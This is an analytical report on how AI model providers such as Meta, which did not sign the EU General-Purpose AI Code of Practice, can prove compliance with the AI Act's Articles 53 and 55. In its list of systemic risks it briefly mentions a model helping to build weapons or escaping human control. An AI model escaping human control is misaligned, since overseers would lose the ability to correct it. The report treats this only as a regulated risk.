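# Proving compliance with EU general-purpose AI rules outside the Code of Practice

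## What the law requires of model providers and the ways to prove compliance

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Much of it concerns AI systems, the finished products that people use, such as a chatbot or a tool for sorting job applications. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which companies build into many products. The European Commission has sole power to enforce Chapter V, and its AI Office supervises compliance.

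Developers of these models must carry out their duties and be able to show the Commission that they have done so. Most large developers do this by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"), a voluntary document of 10 July 2025 that turns the Act's broad duties into specific measures. Meta has not signed it, and xAI signed only one of its three chapters. Both companies have the same duties as other developers, but they have to prove compliance differently.

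The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the whole law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the model providers' duties in Articles 53 and 55 did not change. The amendments changed the legal standing of codes of practice.

### Who counts as a provider

Under Article 3, a provider is any person, company or public body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. This applies whether or not the provider charges for the model and wherever it is based, so a Californian developer with European customers has the same core duties as a French one.

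A developer places a model on the market when it first supplies the model in the Union in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list many examples, including access through a programming interface, a free download from a public repository, and a chatbot or phone app with the model inside. Purely internal use can also count if the process that uses the model is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the Union. The Guidelines do not bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

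A developer can stay outside the scope of the rules by excluding the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way". If another company then builds the model into a product and sells the product in the EU, the European Commission treats that company as the model's provider.

Companies that modify someone else's model can become providers too. The European Commission's rule of thumb is that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 6 × 10^24 operations, the threshold is 2 × 10^24. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of 10^25 operations as the threshold for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for any other. The new provider's documentation, copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the modification. The Commission expected few companies to exceed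 the threshold in 2025.

Providers based outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before they release a model there (Article 54). The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers to the AI Office. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why.

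### The two compute thresholds

A provider's duties depend on two thresholds for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model.

The lower number, 10^23, comes from the European Commission, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model requires "significant generality" without giving a figure. Under the Commission's test, a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training compute is roughly proportional to a model's number of parameters multiplied by its number of training examples, so one figure can represent both. A developer typically needs about 10^23 operations to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The test is only indicative. A model that took 10^24 operations but can only transcribe speech falls outside the rules,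 while a model below the threshold is covered if it handles a wide range of tasks.

The higher number, 10^25, has more legal force because it is in Article 51 of the Act. The Act presumes that a model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and classifies it as a model with systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will cross it. Developers allocate computing power well in advance, so they can learn this before training begins.

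A provider may argue in its notification that its model is an exception. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the European Commission considers the argument. The Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for an exception, because in its view a model with mitigations still poses the risks that they mitigate. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, using criteria in Annex XIII such as the model's capabilities or impact.

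The threshold is still 10^25 in the text of the Act after the Omnibus, but it could change. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports, based on an internal note seen by the news service MLex, that reviewing the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026.

### What every provider owes

Article 53(1) contains four duties, each with a different audience.

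Under point (a), the provider must draw up technical documentation and keep it up to date. The documentation describes how the provider trained and tested the model and gives the results of evaluations. Annex XI of the Act sets out the minimum content. The AI Office and national authorities can ask for the documentation, but the public cannot.

Point (b) concerns downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on the model. The model provider must give them enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own obligations under the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum information required. The model provider may protect its trade secrets when sharing this information.

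Point (c) requires the provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. EU law lets developers copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rights holder has reserved its rights, so the policy must in particular provide for detecting and respecting those reservations. The Act does not require the provider to publish the policy.

Under point (d), the provider must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training. This is the only one of the four documents that the Act requires a provider to make public.

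Providers must prepare the documentation and the summary for each model, but one copyright policy can cover all their models. The European Commission considers a model to begin with the large training run that gives it its general abilities, and treats anything the same provider later does to it as part of the same model. A provider that fine-tunes its model again must therefore update the documentation, but the fine-tuning does not by itself create a second model.

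### What models with systemic risk add

Article 55(1) adds four further duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use;
- track and document serious incidents, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
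- protect the model, and the physical infrastructure it runs on, with adequate cybersecurity.

Systemic risks are risks of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples: a model might help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, escape human control, make cyberattacks easier, manipulate people to their harm or endanger their fundamental rights. Assessing and mitigating these risks continues throughout the model's life.

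Article 55 is loosely worded. It doesn't list required tests or set an acceptable level of risk, and "adequate" cybersecurity could mean many things. With a copyright policy or a training summary, a regulator can at least start by checking that the document exists. Under Article 55, the regulator has to judge whether a company has mitigated a risk well enough, so the choice of criteria matters far more.

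### The open-source exemption

The law requires less of some developers who give their models away. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt providers of free and open-source models from preparing technical documentation, giving information to downstream providers and appointing an authorised representative. The reasoning is that an openly released model already discloses much of what those documents would contain. These providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a training-content summary, because an open release does not necessarily disclose what the developer trained the model on or how the developer dealt with copyright.

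The exemption covers fewer models than people commonly call "open". The provider must publish the model's parameters, including the weights (the learned numbers that make the model work), and information on its architecture and use. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence fails the European Commission's test if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of monthly users. Proportionate restrictions for safety reasons are acceptable.

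A provider can also lose the exemption by making money from the model. This happens if it charges commercial users but gives academics free access, or if it offers the model only on its own website in return for payment or alongside paid advertisements. Requiring users to provide personal data for access generally counts as payment too, unless the data are used only for the model's security.

The open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. A company that releases a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations must still meet every duty in Articles 53, 54 and 55, however permissive the licence. A small open-source developer that has not signed the Code may have to prove compliance with only two duties, whereas a company such as Meta could have to prove compliance with all eight for a model of that size.

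### The Code's three chapters

Independent experts wrote the Code in a process open to companies, researchers and civil society. It was then confirmed as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance by the Commission and the AI Board, through which the member states take part in supervision. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories besides xAI, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

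The Transparency chapter covers points (a) and (b) of Article 53(1). It centres on a standard form where the provider records details such as the model's architecture, data sources and energy use. Signatories also keep the documentation for ten years and normally answer a downstream provider's request within 14 days, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

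The Copyright chapter covers point (c). Signatories promise that their web crawlers will not bypass paywalls and will obey robots.txt, the file that sets out which parts of a website crawlers may read. They also promise to take technical steps against infringing outputs and to give rights holders a way to complain.

The Safety and Security chapter is by far the most demanding, and it applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories define levels of risk in a written framework and decide in advance which are acceptable. They go ahead with a model only if its risks stay within those limits, and they send the AI Office a report on the model before release. They also give independent evaluators access to it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chapter replaces the Act's "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines for reporting serious incidents, as short as two days when critical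 infrastructure is affected.

| Duty | Source in the Act | Open-source model without systemic risk | Matching part of the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Art. 53(1)(a) | Exempt | Transparency |
| Information for downstream providers | Art. 53(1)(b) | Exempt | Transparency |
| Copyright policy | Art. 53(1)(c) | Still due | Copyright |
| Training-content summary | Art. 53(1)(d) | Still due | None; separate Commission template |
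| Authorised representative (non-EU providers) | Art. 54 | Exempt | None |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity | Art. 55(1) | Does not apply | Safety and Security |

No chapter of the Code deals with the training-content summary. Article 53(1)(d) requires providers to follow a template from the AI Office whether or not they have signed the Code, so signing brings no advantage on this point. Because the summaries are public and share one format, they are the easiest place to compare signatories with other providers.

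### Three ways to demonstrate compliance

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) set out, in almost identical words, how a provider can show that it has done all this.

**Harmonised standards** are European technical standards whose references appear in the EU's Official Journal. Following one is the only one of the three routes that gives a provider a presumption of conformity, which means the law treats the provider as complying with the duties the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

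Until a harmonised standard is published, providers "may rely on" a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. This gives them no presumption of conformity, but the European Commission has already accepted the code as a way to measure compliance. The Commission also promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than with other methods.

**Alternative adequate means.** A provider that uses neither a standard nor a code must demonstrate another adequate way of complying, "for assessment by the Commission". This route lets the provider choose its own method, but it carries no presumption of compliance and has no benchmark agreed in advance. The Act does not define "adequate", although Section 5.1 of the Commission's Guidelines sets out some expectations.

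The Omnibus changed the middle route by removing the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, a binding legal measure. Under the old Article 56(6), the Commission could use this power to give a code "general validity within the Union", though the Act did not specify what that would have meant for a company that had not signed. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. The European Parliament and Council explained in recital 41, part of the preamble, that codes "have limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity, so formal approval is not strictly necessary.

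Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still refer to providers who do not adhere to an "approved" code, although the procedure for approving one has been removed. Recital 41 suggests the sensible reading, which is that providers may rely on a code "assessed as adequate". The recital also contains an error, citing Article 54(2), on authorised representatives, where it must mean 55(2). This is unlikely to affect signatories. For companies outside the Code, the change confirms that the Code has no binding force of its own and that the Commission can no longer give it general validity by decree.

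### When the duties apply

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Any model placed on the EU market since then has had to comply from its first day there, including with the training summary requirement, as Paul Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* points out. The Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, took effect on 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

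The Omnibus did not move these dates. It delayed other parts of the Act, chiefly the rules on high-risk AI systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), less than a week before enforcement began. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), published three days later, gives the same 2026 and 2027 dates for models.

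Until August 2027, one company can have newer models that are open to enforcement and older ones that are still in their transition period. The European Commission holds that everything a provider builds on one large training run is the same model, so an update released in 2026 could arguably share the later deadline of a model first released in early 2025.

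## From the 2024 law to July 2025: how the route outside the Code was defined

The route for companies outside the Code is based on one sentence in the Act, at the end of paragraph 4 in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page. Providers who do not adhere to an approved code of practice or comply with a harmonised standard "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". *Article 55* has the same sentence for models with systemic risk. The Commission published a draft of its interpretation in April 2025 and the final version on 18 July, fifteen days before the duties took effect.

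### What the sentence requires

Under the 2024 law, companies "may rely" on a code, so they can ignore the Code of Practice. Under the same paragraph, however, a company that does so "shall" demonstrate its compliance in some other way, and the Commission judges the result.

The preamble presents this route as an option. In the text given by ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 117 Implementation of harmonised codes of practice by the EU Commission*, providers should "be able to demonstrate compliance using alternative adequate means" when no code or standard is available, or when "they choose not to rely on those". A company therefore needs no special reason for staying outside the Code. This is compatible with the obligation in the articles, because a company that chooses this route must still supply the proof.

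The sentence has a drafting problem because it covers providers who do not adhere to a code "or" do not comply with a standard. Read literally, it would also require a company that had signed the Code but followed no harmonised standard to demonstrate alternative means, which would make signing pointless. The sensible reading is that the duty falls only on companies that use neither.

The provider must demonstrate its "means of compliance", the measures it takes to fulfil a duty. The European Commission writes in its FAQ on the Guidelines that providers "must present arguments for why such means are adequate". A company with its own procedure for reporting serious incidents, for example, would have to describe the procedure and explain why reports will reach the AI Office "without undue delay", as Article 55 requires.

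The hardest word to interpret is "adequate", which could mean "as good as the Code" or "good enough to fulfil the legal duty". Two other articles suggest the second meaning.

Article 41 lets the Commission adopt common specifications, technical rules that stand in for a harmonised standard when the standards bodies do not produce a satisfactory one. A provider that departs from them must justify that it complies with its duties "to a level at least equivalent thereto", in the wording reproduced by activeMind.legal. Parliament and Council therefore knew how to make a benchmark a minimum, but did not do so in Articles 53(4) and 55(2).

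Article 56(6), as the European Union (2024) first adopted it, required the AI Office and the AI Board to assess whether codes "cover the obligations provided for in Articles 53 and 55" and to publish their assessment of "adequacy". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, kept this test. A company's own measures ought therefore to be adequate if they also cover those obligations.

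On that reading, a company can depart from the Code and still comply. For example, signatories normally answer a downstream provider's request within 14 days, but Article 53(1)(b) contains no such deadline. A company that took three weeks could argue that its customers still received everything listed in Annex XII.

The argument is harder to make under Article 55. Its wording is so loose that a company can't easily show that its measures meet the duty without some outside criteria to compare them with. The Code provides detailed criteria that the Commission has already accepted.

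### What the Act does not specify

The Act sets no form or deadline for demonstrating compliance outside the Code, and it does not require the Commission to reach a decision. By contrast, when a provider disputes its model's classification as one with systemic risk, the Commission has to accept or reject the provider's arguments. If it accepts them, the extra duties end when the Commission informs the provider.

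For alternative means, the procedure provides for an "assessment" but specifies no steps after it. A company could submit a full account of its measures and wait a year without hearing whether the Commission considered them adequate.

The Act also doesn't list acceptable evidence. Annexes XI and XII set the minimum content of other documents, but no annex covers alternative means. Articles 53(7) and 55(3) apply the Act's confidentiality rules to information that the authorities obtain under those articles, so companies can't easily learn from each other's submissions unless the companies that made them publish them.

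Signatories do not get a certificate of compliance either. The Code's objectives, set out in the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Signatories still know in advance which measures the Commission will look for.

### Section 5.1 and the signing FAQ

Section 5.1 of the Guidelines is about two pages long, and most of it concerns the effects of following a code. A single paragraph covers non-signatories. The European Commission expects them to demonstrate compliance through "other adequate means" and says they "will have to report the measures they have implemented to the AI Office".

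Companies that do not follow the Code should also explain how their measures fulfil their legal duties. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares a company's measures with those in a code assessed as adequate. It presents this as an example ("for instance"), so a company may organise its explanation differently. It could address each duty in Articles 53 and 55 without mentioning the Code.

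Non-signatories may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models so that the AI Office can evaluate them. The Commission expects to make these requests "throughout the entire model lifecycle". It counts the lifecycle from the large training run, so the requests could in principle begin before release and continue through every later update.

The Commission's reason is that the AI Office "will have less of an understanding" of how these companies comply, so it will typically need more detail, including about changes to a model. This is reasonable, because when a company has signed the Safety and Security chapter, the AI Office already knows from the company's pre-release report how it assessed the risks and what it decided. For a non-signatory, the AI Office has only what the company chooses to send. Signatories may well provide just as much information in total,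 but in a known format and at known times.

The European Commission repeats these expectations almost word for word in its FAQ on signing the Code. It adds that companies can sign or withdraw at any time. A decision to stay outside in the summer of 2025 was therefore reversible.

The Commission offered signatories better terms. The AI Office promised them "streamlined compliance" in the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), published the day before the Guidelines. Under Section 5.1 of the Guidelines, the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code, and it says they will benefit from "increased trust". If it fines a signatory, it may treat commitments the company carried out in line with the Code as a mitigating factor. A company that opts out of a chapter loses the Code's help in proving compliance with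 the duties in that chapter.

Signatories also had some leeway in the first year. The signing FAQ says they might need time, for instance to implement the cybersecurity measures, and that the AI Office would "not necessarily" consider them to have broken their commitments if they did not implement everything at once. The FAQ on the Guidelines omits "necessarily", which makes the assurance stronger. Both FAQs describe such companies as acting in good faith, and neither extends the assurance to non-signatories. The leeway ended when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect.

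### From the April draft to the final text

The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) already contained most of this, including the report to the AI Office, the gap analysis and the extra requests. Companies and others could comment on the working paper until 22 May, and the Commission later changed several details.

| Point | April draft | July final text |
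|---|---|---|
| Standard for the company's own means | "Adequate, effective, and proportionate" | "Adequate" |
| Report to the AI Office | The way to demonstrate compliance | A separate step that companies "will have to" take |
| Gap analysis | No indication of what to compare | Compares the company's measures with those in a code |
| Reason for extra requests | There "may be less clarity" about compliance | The AI Office "will have less of an understanding" |
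| Timing of extra requests | Not stated | The model's entire lifecycle |
| Possible reduction of fines | For commitments "made" in a code | For commitments "implemented in line with" a code |

The change to the gap analysis matters most. Under the April wording, a company could have compared its practices with the Act itself. In the final text, the Commission's only example compares them with the Code. A company that follows this example has to explain each departure from the Code, even though it declined to sign it.

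The Commission also dropped the words "effective" and "proportionate" and returned to the Act's own term, "adequate". This brought the Guidelines closer to the law, since neither dropped word is in Articles 53(4) or 55(2). "Effective" would have raised the question of whether a measure works in practice, as well as whether it covers the duty. "Proportionate" might have helped smaller companies, which could have argued that a large developer's procedures were excessive for them.

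The Commission's wording on reporting moved further from the law. The April draft presented the report as a way to meet the duty to demonstrate compliance, but the later phrase "will have to report" sounds like a separate duty.

### Reporting without a request

The law firm Orrick noticed the problem within two weeks. Its *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final Guidelines, points out that the Commission specifies no legal basis for expecting non-signatories to provide information "except upon request". Orrick thinks the same is true of some of the proactive reporting described elsewhere in the Guidelines. The AI Office expects such reporting from all providers of models with systemic risk, but only signatories have committed to it, as part of the Code.

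The Act's text can be read as requiring an unprompted report. Article 53(1)(a) requires a provider to draw up technical documentation to supply "upon request", but Article 53(4) has no such qualification. A provider "shall demonstrate" its means of compliance "for assessment by the Commission", and the Commission can hardly assess something it has not received.

But elsewhere in Chapter V, when Parliament and Council wanted companies to act unprompted, they wrote that companies must notify or report, and gave some indication of when, such as the two-week limit for notifying a model with systemic risk. Article 53(4) has no such verb and no time limit. It would also be odd if a company could keep its technical documentation until the AI Office asked for it but had to submit a report covering much of the same ground without being asked.

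The Act is probably best read as requiring a non-signatory to have its demonstration of compliance ready and produce it when the Commission asks. The contrary reading is arguable, though, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page lists the documents that companies should submit through EU SEND, its secure platform. The page cites an article of the Act for notifications, requests for reassessment and incident reports, and it cites measures in the Code for the safety framework and model report. For reports from non-signatories, it cites only Section 5.1 of the Guidelines. According to the page, these companies should explain how they "intend to comply", but under Section 5.1 they should report measures they have already implemented. A company could reasonably wonder whether the AI Office wants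 a plan or an account of measures already taken.

Section 5.1 can't create a duty that is missing from the Act, because the Guidelines do not bind providers. If Article 53(4) doesn't require an unprompted report, a company that sends none fails to meet the AI Office's expectations but doesn't break the law. The same goes for the gap analysis, which is only an example of how to explain compliance.

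The Commission can get round the problem by requesting information under Article 91, and Article 53(3) requires providers to cooperate with it "as necessary". Once a company receives a formal request, whether it should have contacted the Commission first no longer matters much. The Commission could make such requests only from 2 August 2026, so the legal uncertainty mattered most in the first year, when reports from non-signatories depended largely on their willingness to send them.

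### Who has to prove a breach

The words "shall demonstrate" clearly require the provider to act, but it is less clear what happens if the Commission considers the demonstration inadequate and wants to impose a fine.

In disputes over whether a model poses systemic risk, the provider bears the burden because, as Orrick notes, it must rebut a presumption in the Act. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) contain no comparable presumption that a company outside the Code is breaking the law.

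Without one, the ordinary rule should apply. An authority that wants to punish a company has to prove the infringement, as the Commission must in competition cases. If the Commission alleged that a non-signatory had inadequate cybersecurity, it would have to establish what protection the company had and why that protection fell short of what Article 55 requires. Showing that the company had departed from the Code would not be enough, because the Code is voluntary and the Act allows other ways to comply.

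The Commission could instead argue that failing to demonstrate adequate means is itself a breach, separate from any failure in the company's cybersecurity or risk mitigation. It would then need to show only that the company had offered no convincing explanation, and most of the burden would in practice shift to the company. The mandatory "shall" supports this argument, but the paragraph as a whole concerns ways of proving compliance with the duties in paragraph 1, which suggests that it adds no further substantive duty.

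The second argument would be strongest against a company that had ignored a request, and much weaker against one that had submitted a reasoned account the Commission disagreed with. Whatever the formal rule, a company with good records is in a better position, because it holds most of the relevant evidence and the Commission will draw its own conclusions if the company withholds that evidence.

Signatories of the Code have no presumption of compliance, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) points out. Some commentators have nevertheless described them as having a legal advantage. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* correctly says that companies outside the Code lack "the benefit of a presumption of compliance" and will have to prove that they comply, but signatories lack that presumption too. The Commission's promise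 to focus on whether signatories follow the Code is valuable in practice, but it doesn't change who must prove an infringement.

### The lawyers' criticism and the Commission's answer

Lawyers raised the legal uncertainty for non-signatories before the Guidelines were published. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* summarises a statement by Barry Scannell and Leo Moore of the law firm William Fry, who questioned how voluntary the Code was. They argued that it created a two-tier system, because signatories that fell short would get help and the benefit of the doubt until August 2026, while companies outside the Code would face immediate legal risk.

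They were right about the difference in treatment, which the Commission states openly. But calling the risk "immediate" goes too far, at least for fines, because the Commission could not impose any during the first year. In its Guidelines, the Commission also describes the fines available from August 2026 as applying to providers "not fully compliant on that date", which suggests it has little interest in punishing companies for earlier shortcomings they have since corrected.

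After reading the Guidelines, the law firm Paul, Weiss concluded that "the Code is King" and called it the only safe harbour that exists. This is a fair description of the incentives, but it overstates the Code's legal effect. A safe harbour normally protects companies that meet its conditions, whereas a company can follow the Code and still be found in breach of the Act.

The Commission answers partly that it needs more information from companies it knows less about. It also promises a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach" to supervision in general, and the Guidelines invite any provider that expects difficulties to contact the AI Office. But the FAQ on the Guidelines offers close collaboration during the first year "in particular" to providers that adhere to the Code.

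This explains why the AI Office will ask non-signatories more questions, but not which answers would be good enough. The Commission insists that it will always have to assess each case individually. That is a defensible way to treat companies with different models and methods, but they must commit money and staff to measures before they know whether the Commission will accept them. A company could narrow the information gap by sending a thorough report. On the Commission's own reasoning, it should then receive fewer requests, although the Commission has not promised this.

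## Summer 2025: which providers stayed outside the Code, and why

Companies had about three weeks to decide whether to sign the Code before the duties took effect. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) announced the final text on 10 July 2025 and credited it to thirteen independent experts, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. The AI Office asked existing providers to sign before 1 August, but a company can sign at any time by sending in a form signed by a senior executive.

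OpenAI and Mistral AI said early on that they would sign the Code, according to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025). On 18 July, Microsoft's president told Reuters that the company would probably sign too (*Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines*, 2025). Meta refused the same day. On 30 July, Google agreed to sign. xAI announced its support a day later but signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

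The Commission confirmed on 1 August that the Code was an adequate way to demonstrate compliance (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). It published the first list of signatories that day, with 26 companies besides xAI. The companies that promised in July to sign did not yet know for certain that the Commission would accept the Code.

### Meta's refusal

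Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced the decision on LinkedIn. His reasons, in the text reproduced by TheFly, were that the Code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contains "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He did not name any of these measures.

Kaplan also cited a letter in which 44 large European businesses, including Airbus, Bosch and Siemens, asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock" on implementation. He said Meta shared their concern that over-reach would hold back the development of advanced models in Europe. But refusing the Code did not give Meta the delay the businesses wanted, because its duties under the Act still began on 2 August.

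The complaint about legal uncertainty has some basis in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025), even though a company outside the Code has no agreed benchmark. Measure 1.3 requires signatories to obey robots.txt and "other appropriate machine-readable protocols" through which rights holders reserve their rights. Some of these protocols were still to be agreed in discussions at EU level, so a company that signed in July 2025 was promising to follow technical rules that might not exist yet.

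A signatory could also carry out every measure in the chapter and still lose a copyright case to a newspaper or a record label. The chapter's recitals state that following the Code "does not constitute compliance with Union law on copyright and related rights".

These points apply to only one chapter, though, and the Commission had already said that companies could opt out of individual chapters. MLex noted that Meta still refused. If copyright had been Meta's only concern, it could have signed the other two chapters.

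Meta does accept some voluntary commitments. In September 2026, it joined Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan based on independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as part of a self-regulatory approach. The EU Code is voluntary too, but signatories use it to prove that they meet legal duties, and the Commission can fine companies that breach those duties.

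### Does the Code go beyond the Act?

Kaplan's second reason can be checked against Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act, which requires providers to have a policy to comply with EU copyright law and "in particular" to identify and respect rights reservations, including through state-of-the-art technologies. Three measures in the Code's Copyright chapter relate to this duty in different ways.

Measure 1.3's commitment to obey robots.txt stays close to the Act, because a developer would have to read the file anyway to detect copyright reservations. The measure is slightly broader than the legal duty because signatories must follow all robots.txt instructions, and a website may block crawlers for reasons unrelated to copyright, such as saving bandwidth. Signatories must also publish information about their crawlers and let rights holders receive automatic notice of changes, neither of which the Act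 mentions.

Under Measure 1.4, signatories commit to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against outputs that reproduce protected training content in an infringing manner. They must also prohibit infringing uses in their terms or, if the model is open source, warn users against such uses in the documentation. Article 53(1)(c) doesn't mention outputs, but it requires a policy for complying with copyright law as a whole, and an output can infringe copyright. The experts removed a stricter requirement during drafting, and as Communia (2025) points out, the final version has no measure against "memorisation", where the model itself stores training works in a form it can reproduce.

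Kaplan's case is strongest on Measure 1.5. Signatories must name a contact for rights holders and accept electronic complaints about breaches of the chapter. They must handle complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, unless a complaint is manifestly unfounded or repeats one they have already answered. Article 53(1)(c) requires a policy but does not mention a complaints procedure, so a company could have a thorough policy and apply it carefully without having the procedure that Measure 1.5 requires.

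Several lawyers also thought the chapter had become stricter. Freshfields found that firm commitments had replaced promises of "best efforts" throughout the chapter since the third draft. The William Fry lawyers whose criticism Digital Watch summarised called the section quasi-regulatory. For example, they said, an earlier draft required reasonable efforts to avoid crawling websites that infringe copyright, whereas signatories to the final version must exclude them. But the experts had also relaxed the chapter by dropping a proposal to make developers check the source of copyrighted data bought from others.

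It is harder to tell whether the Safety and Security chapter adds to the Act, because Article 55 is so vague. According to Digital Policy Alert, the chapter requires evaluations to be reproducible and to inform decisions about which risks are acceptable. Article 55 mentions neither requirement, but a company can hardly tell whether it has mitigated a risk enough without deciding how much of it to accept. The report that signatories send the AI Office before releasing a model is a clearer addition, because Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents but doesn't require a report before release.

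The Commission's opinion of 1 August confirmed that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, as CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports. This does not settle Kaplan's objection that the Code covers too much, because a code could meet those requirements and still go beyond them.

He was therefore right that some measures exceed the Act's wording, but "far beyond" is too strong for the ones examined here. Most of them spell out a broad duty, and the additions are mainly procedural. The additions still matter to companies that object to them, because the Commission allows opt-outs only from whole chapters. A company that objects only to the complaints procedure must either accept it or opt out of the entire Copyright chapter.

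### Companies that signed with reservations

Google shared some of Meta's concerns but signed the Code. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google warned that "departures from EU copyright law", slower approvals and requirements that expose trade secrets could harm European competitiveness. It acknowledged that the final version was better than earlier drafts, and said it would work with the AI Office to keep the Code proportionate.

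Google's worry about trade secrets shows that an objection to the Code doesn't necessarily justify staying outside it. The AI Office can request technical documentation from any provider covered by the documentation duty, and it has warned non-signatories to expect more requests. A company that refused to sign to protect its secrets might therefore disclose more to the regulator, although the Act's confidentiality rules would apply.

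xAI was harsher, calling the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach" in a statement quoted by The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, also objected to the final Code, according to Piracy Monitor's *EU's AI Code of Practice includes transparency, copyright and security requirements*. Amazon and Google then signed it. Dislike of the Code was fairly common among large developers, so it cannot by itself explain why Meta stayed outside.

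### Who else is absent

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that, as of 30 July 2025, Meta was the only US tech giant to have said it would not sign the Code. Apple and Nvidia are also missing from the European Commission's September 2026 list of signatories, as are the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. None of these companies was on the earlier lists from August 2025 and April 2026 either.

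Meta publicly refused to sign the Code and gave its reasons. For the other six, the list shows only that they have not signed. Any of them might have rejected the Code, decided to wait, or concluded that it had little to gain, so they cannot all be counted as opponents.

Some of the other companies outside the Code may have fewer duties than Meta. A company that keeps a model off the EU market has no duties for that model. The four Chinese developers have all released models whose weights anyone can download, so the open-source exemption could also reduce their duties.

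If a developer's model took 5 × 10^24 operations to train and its licence meets the Commission's conditions, the developer needs only a copyright policy and a training-content summary, unless the Commission has designated the model as one with systemic risk. Only the Copyright chapter would help this developer prove compliance, because the other two cover duties it does not have and no chapter covers the summary. It therefore has much less reason to sign than a developer that must comply with all eight duties.

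The exemption applies to models rather than companies, so an assessment of DeepSeek or Alibaba would have to cover each model's licence, training compute and availability in the EU.

### How the list changed

The number of full signatories rose from 26 to 28 and then fell to 21, according to successive copies of the European Commission's page. Every copy lists xAI separately, as a signatory to one chapter.

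| Date of the page | Full signatories | Changes since the previous copy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | 26 | First list |
| 17 April 2026 | 28 | Black Forest Labs and LINAGORA added; re-inventa listed in place of Re-AuditIA |
| 1 August 2026 | 21 | AI Studio Delta added; Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing gone |
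| 9 September 2026 | 21 | None |

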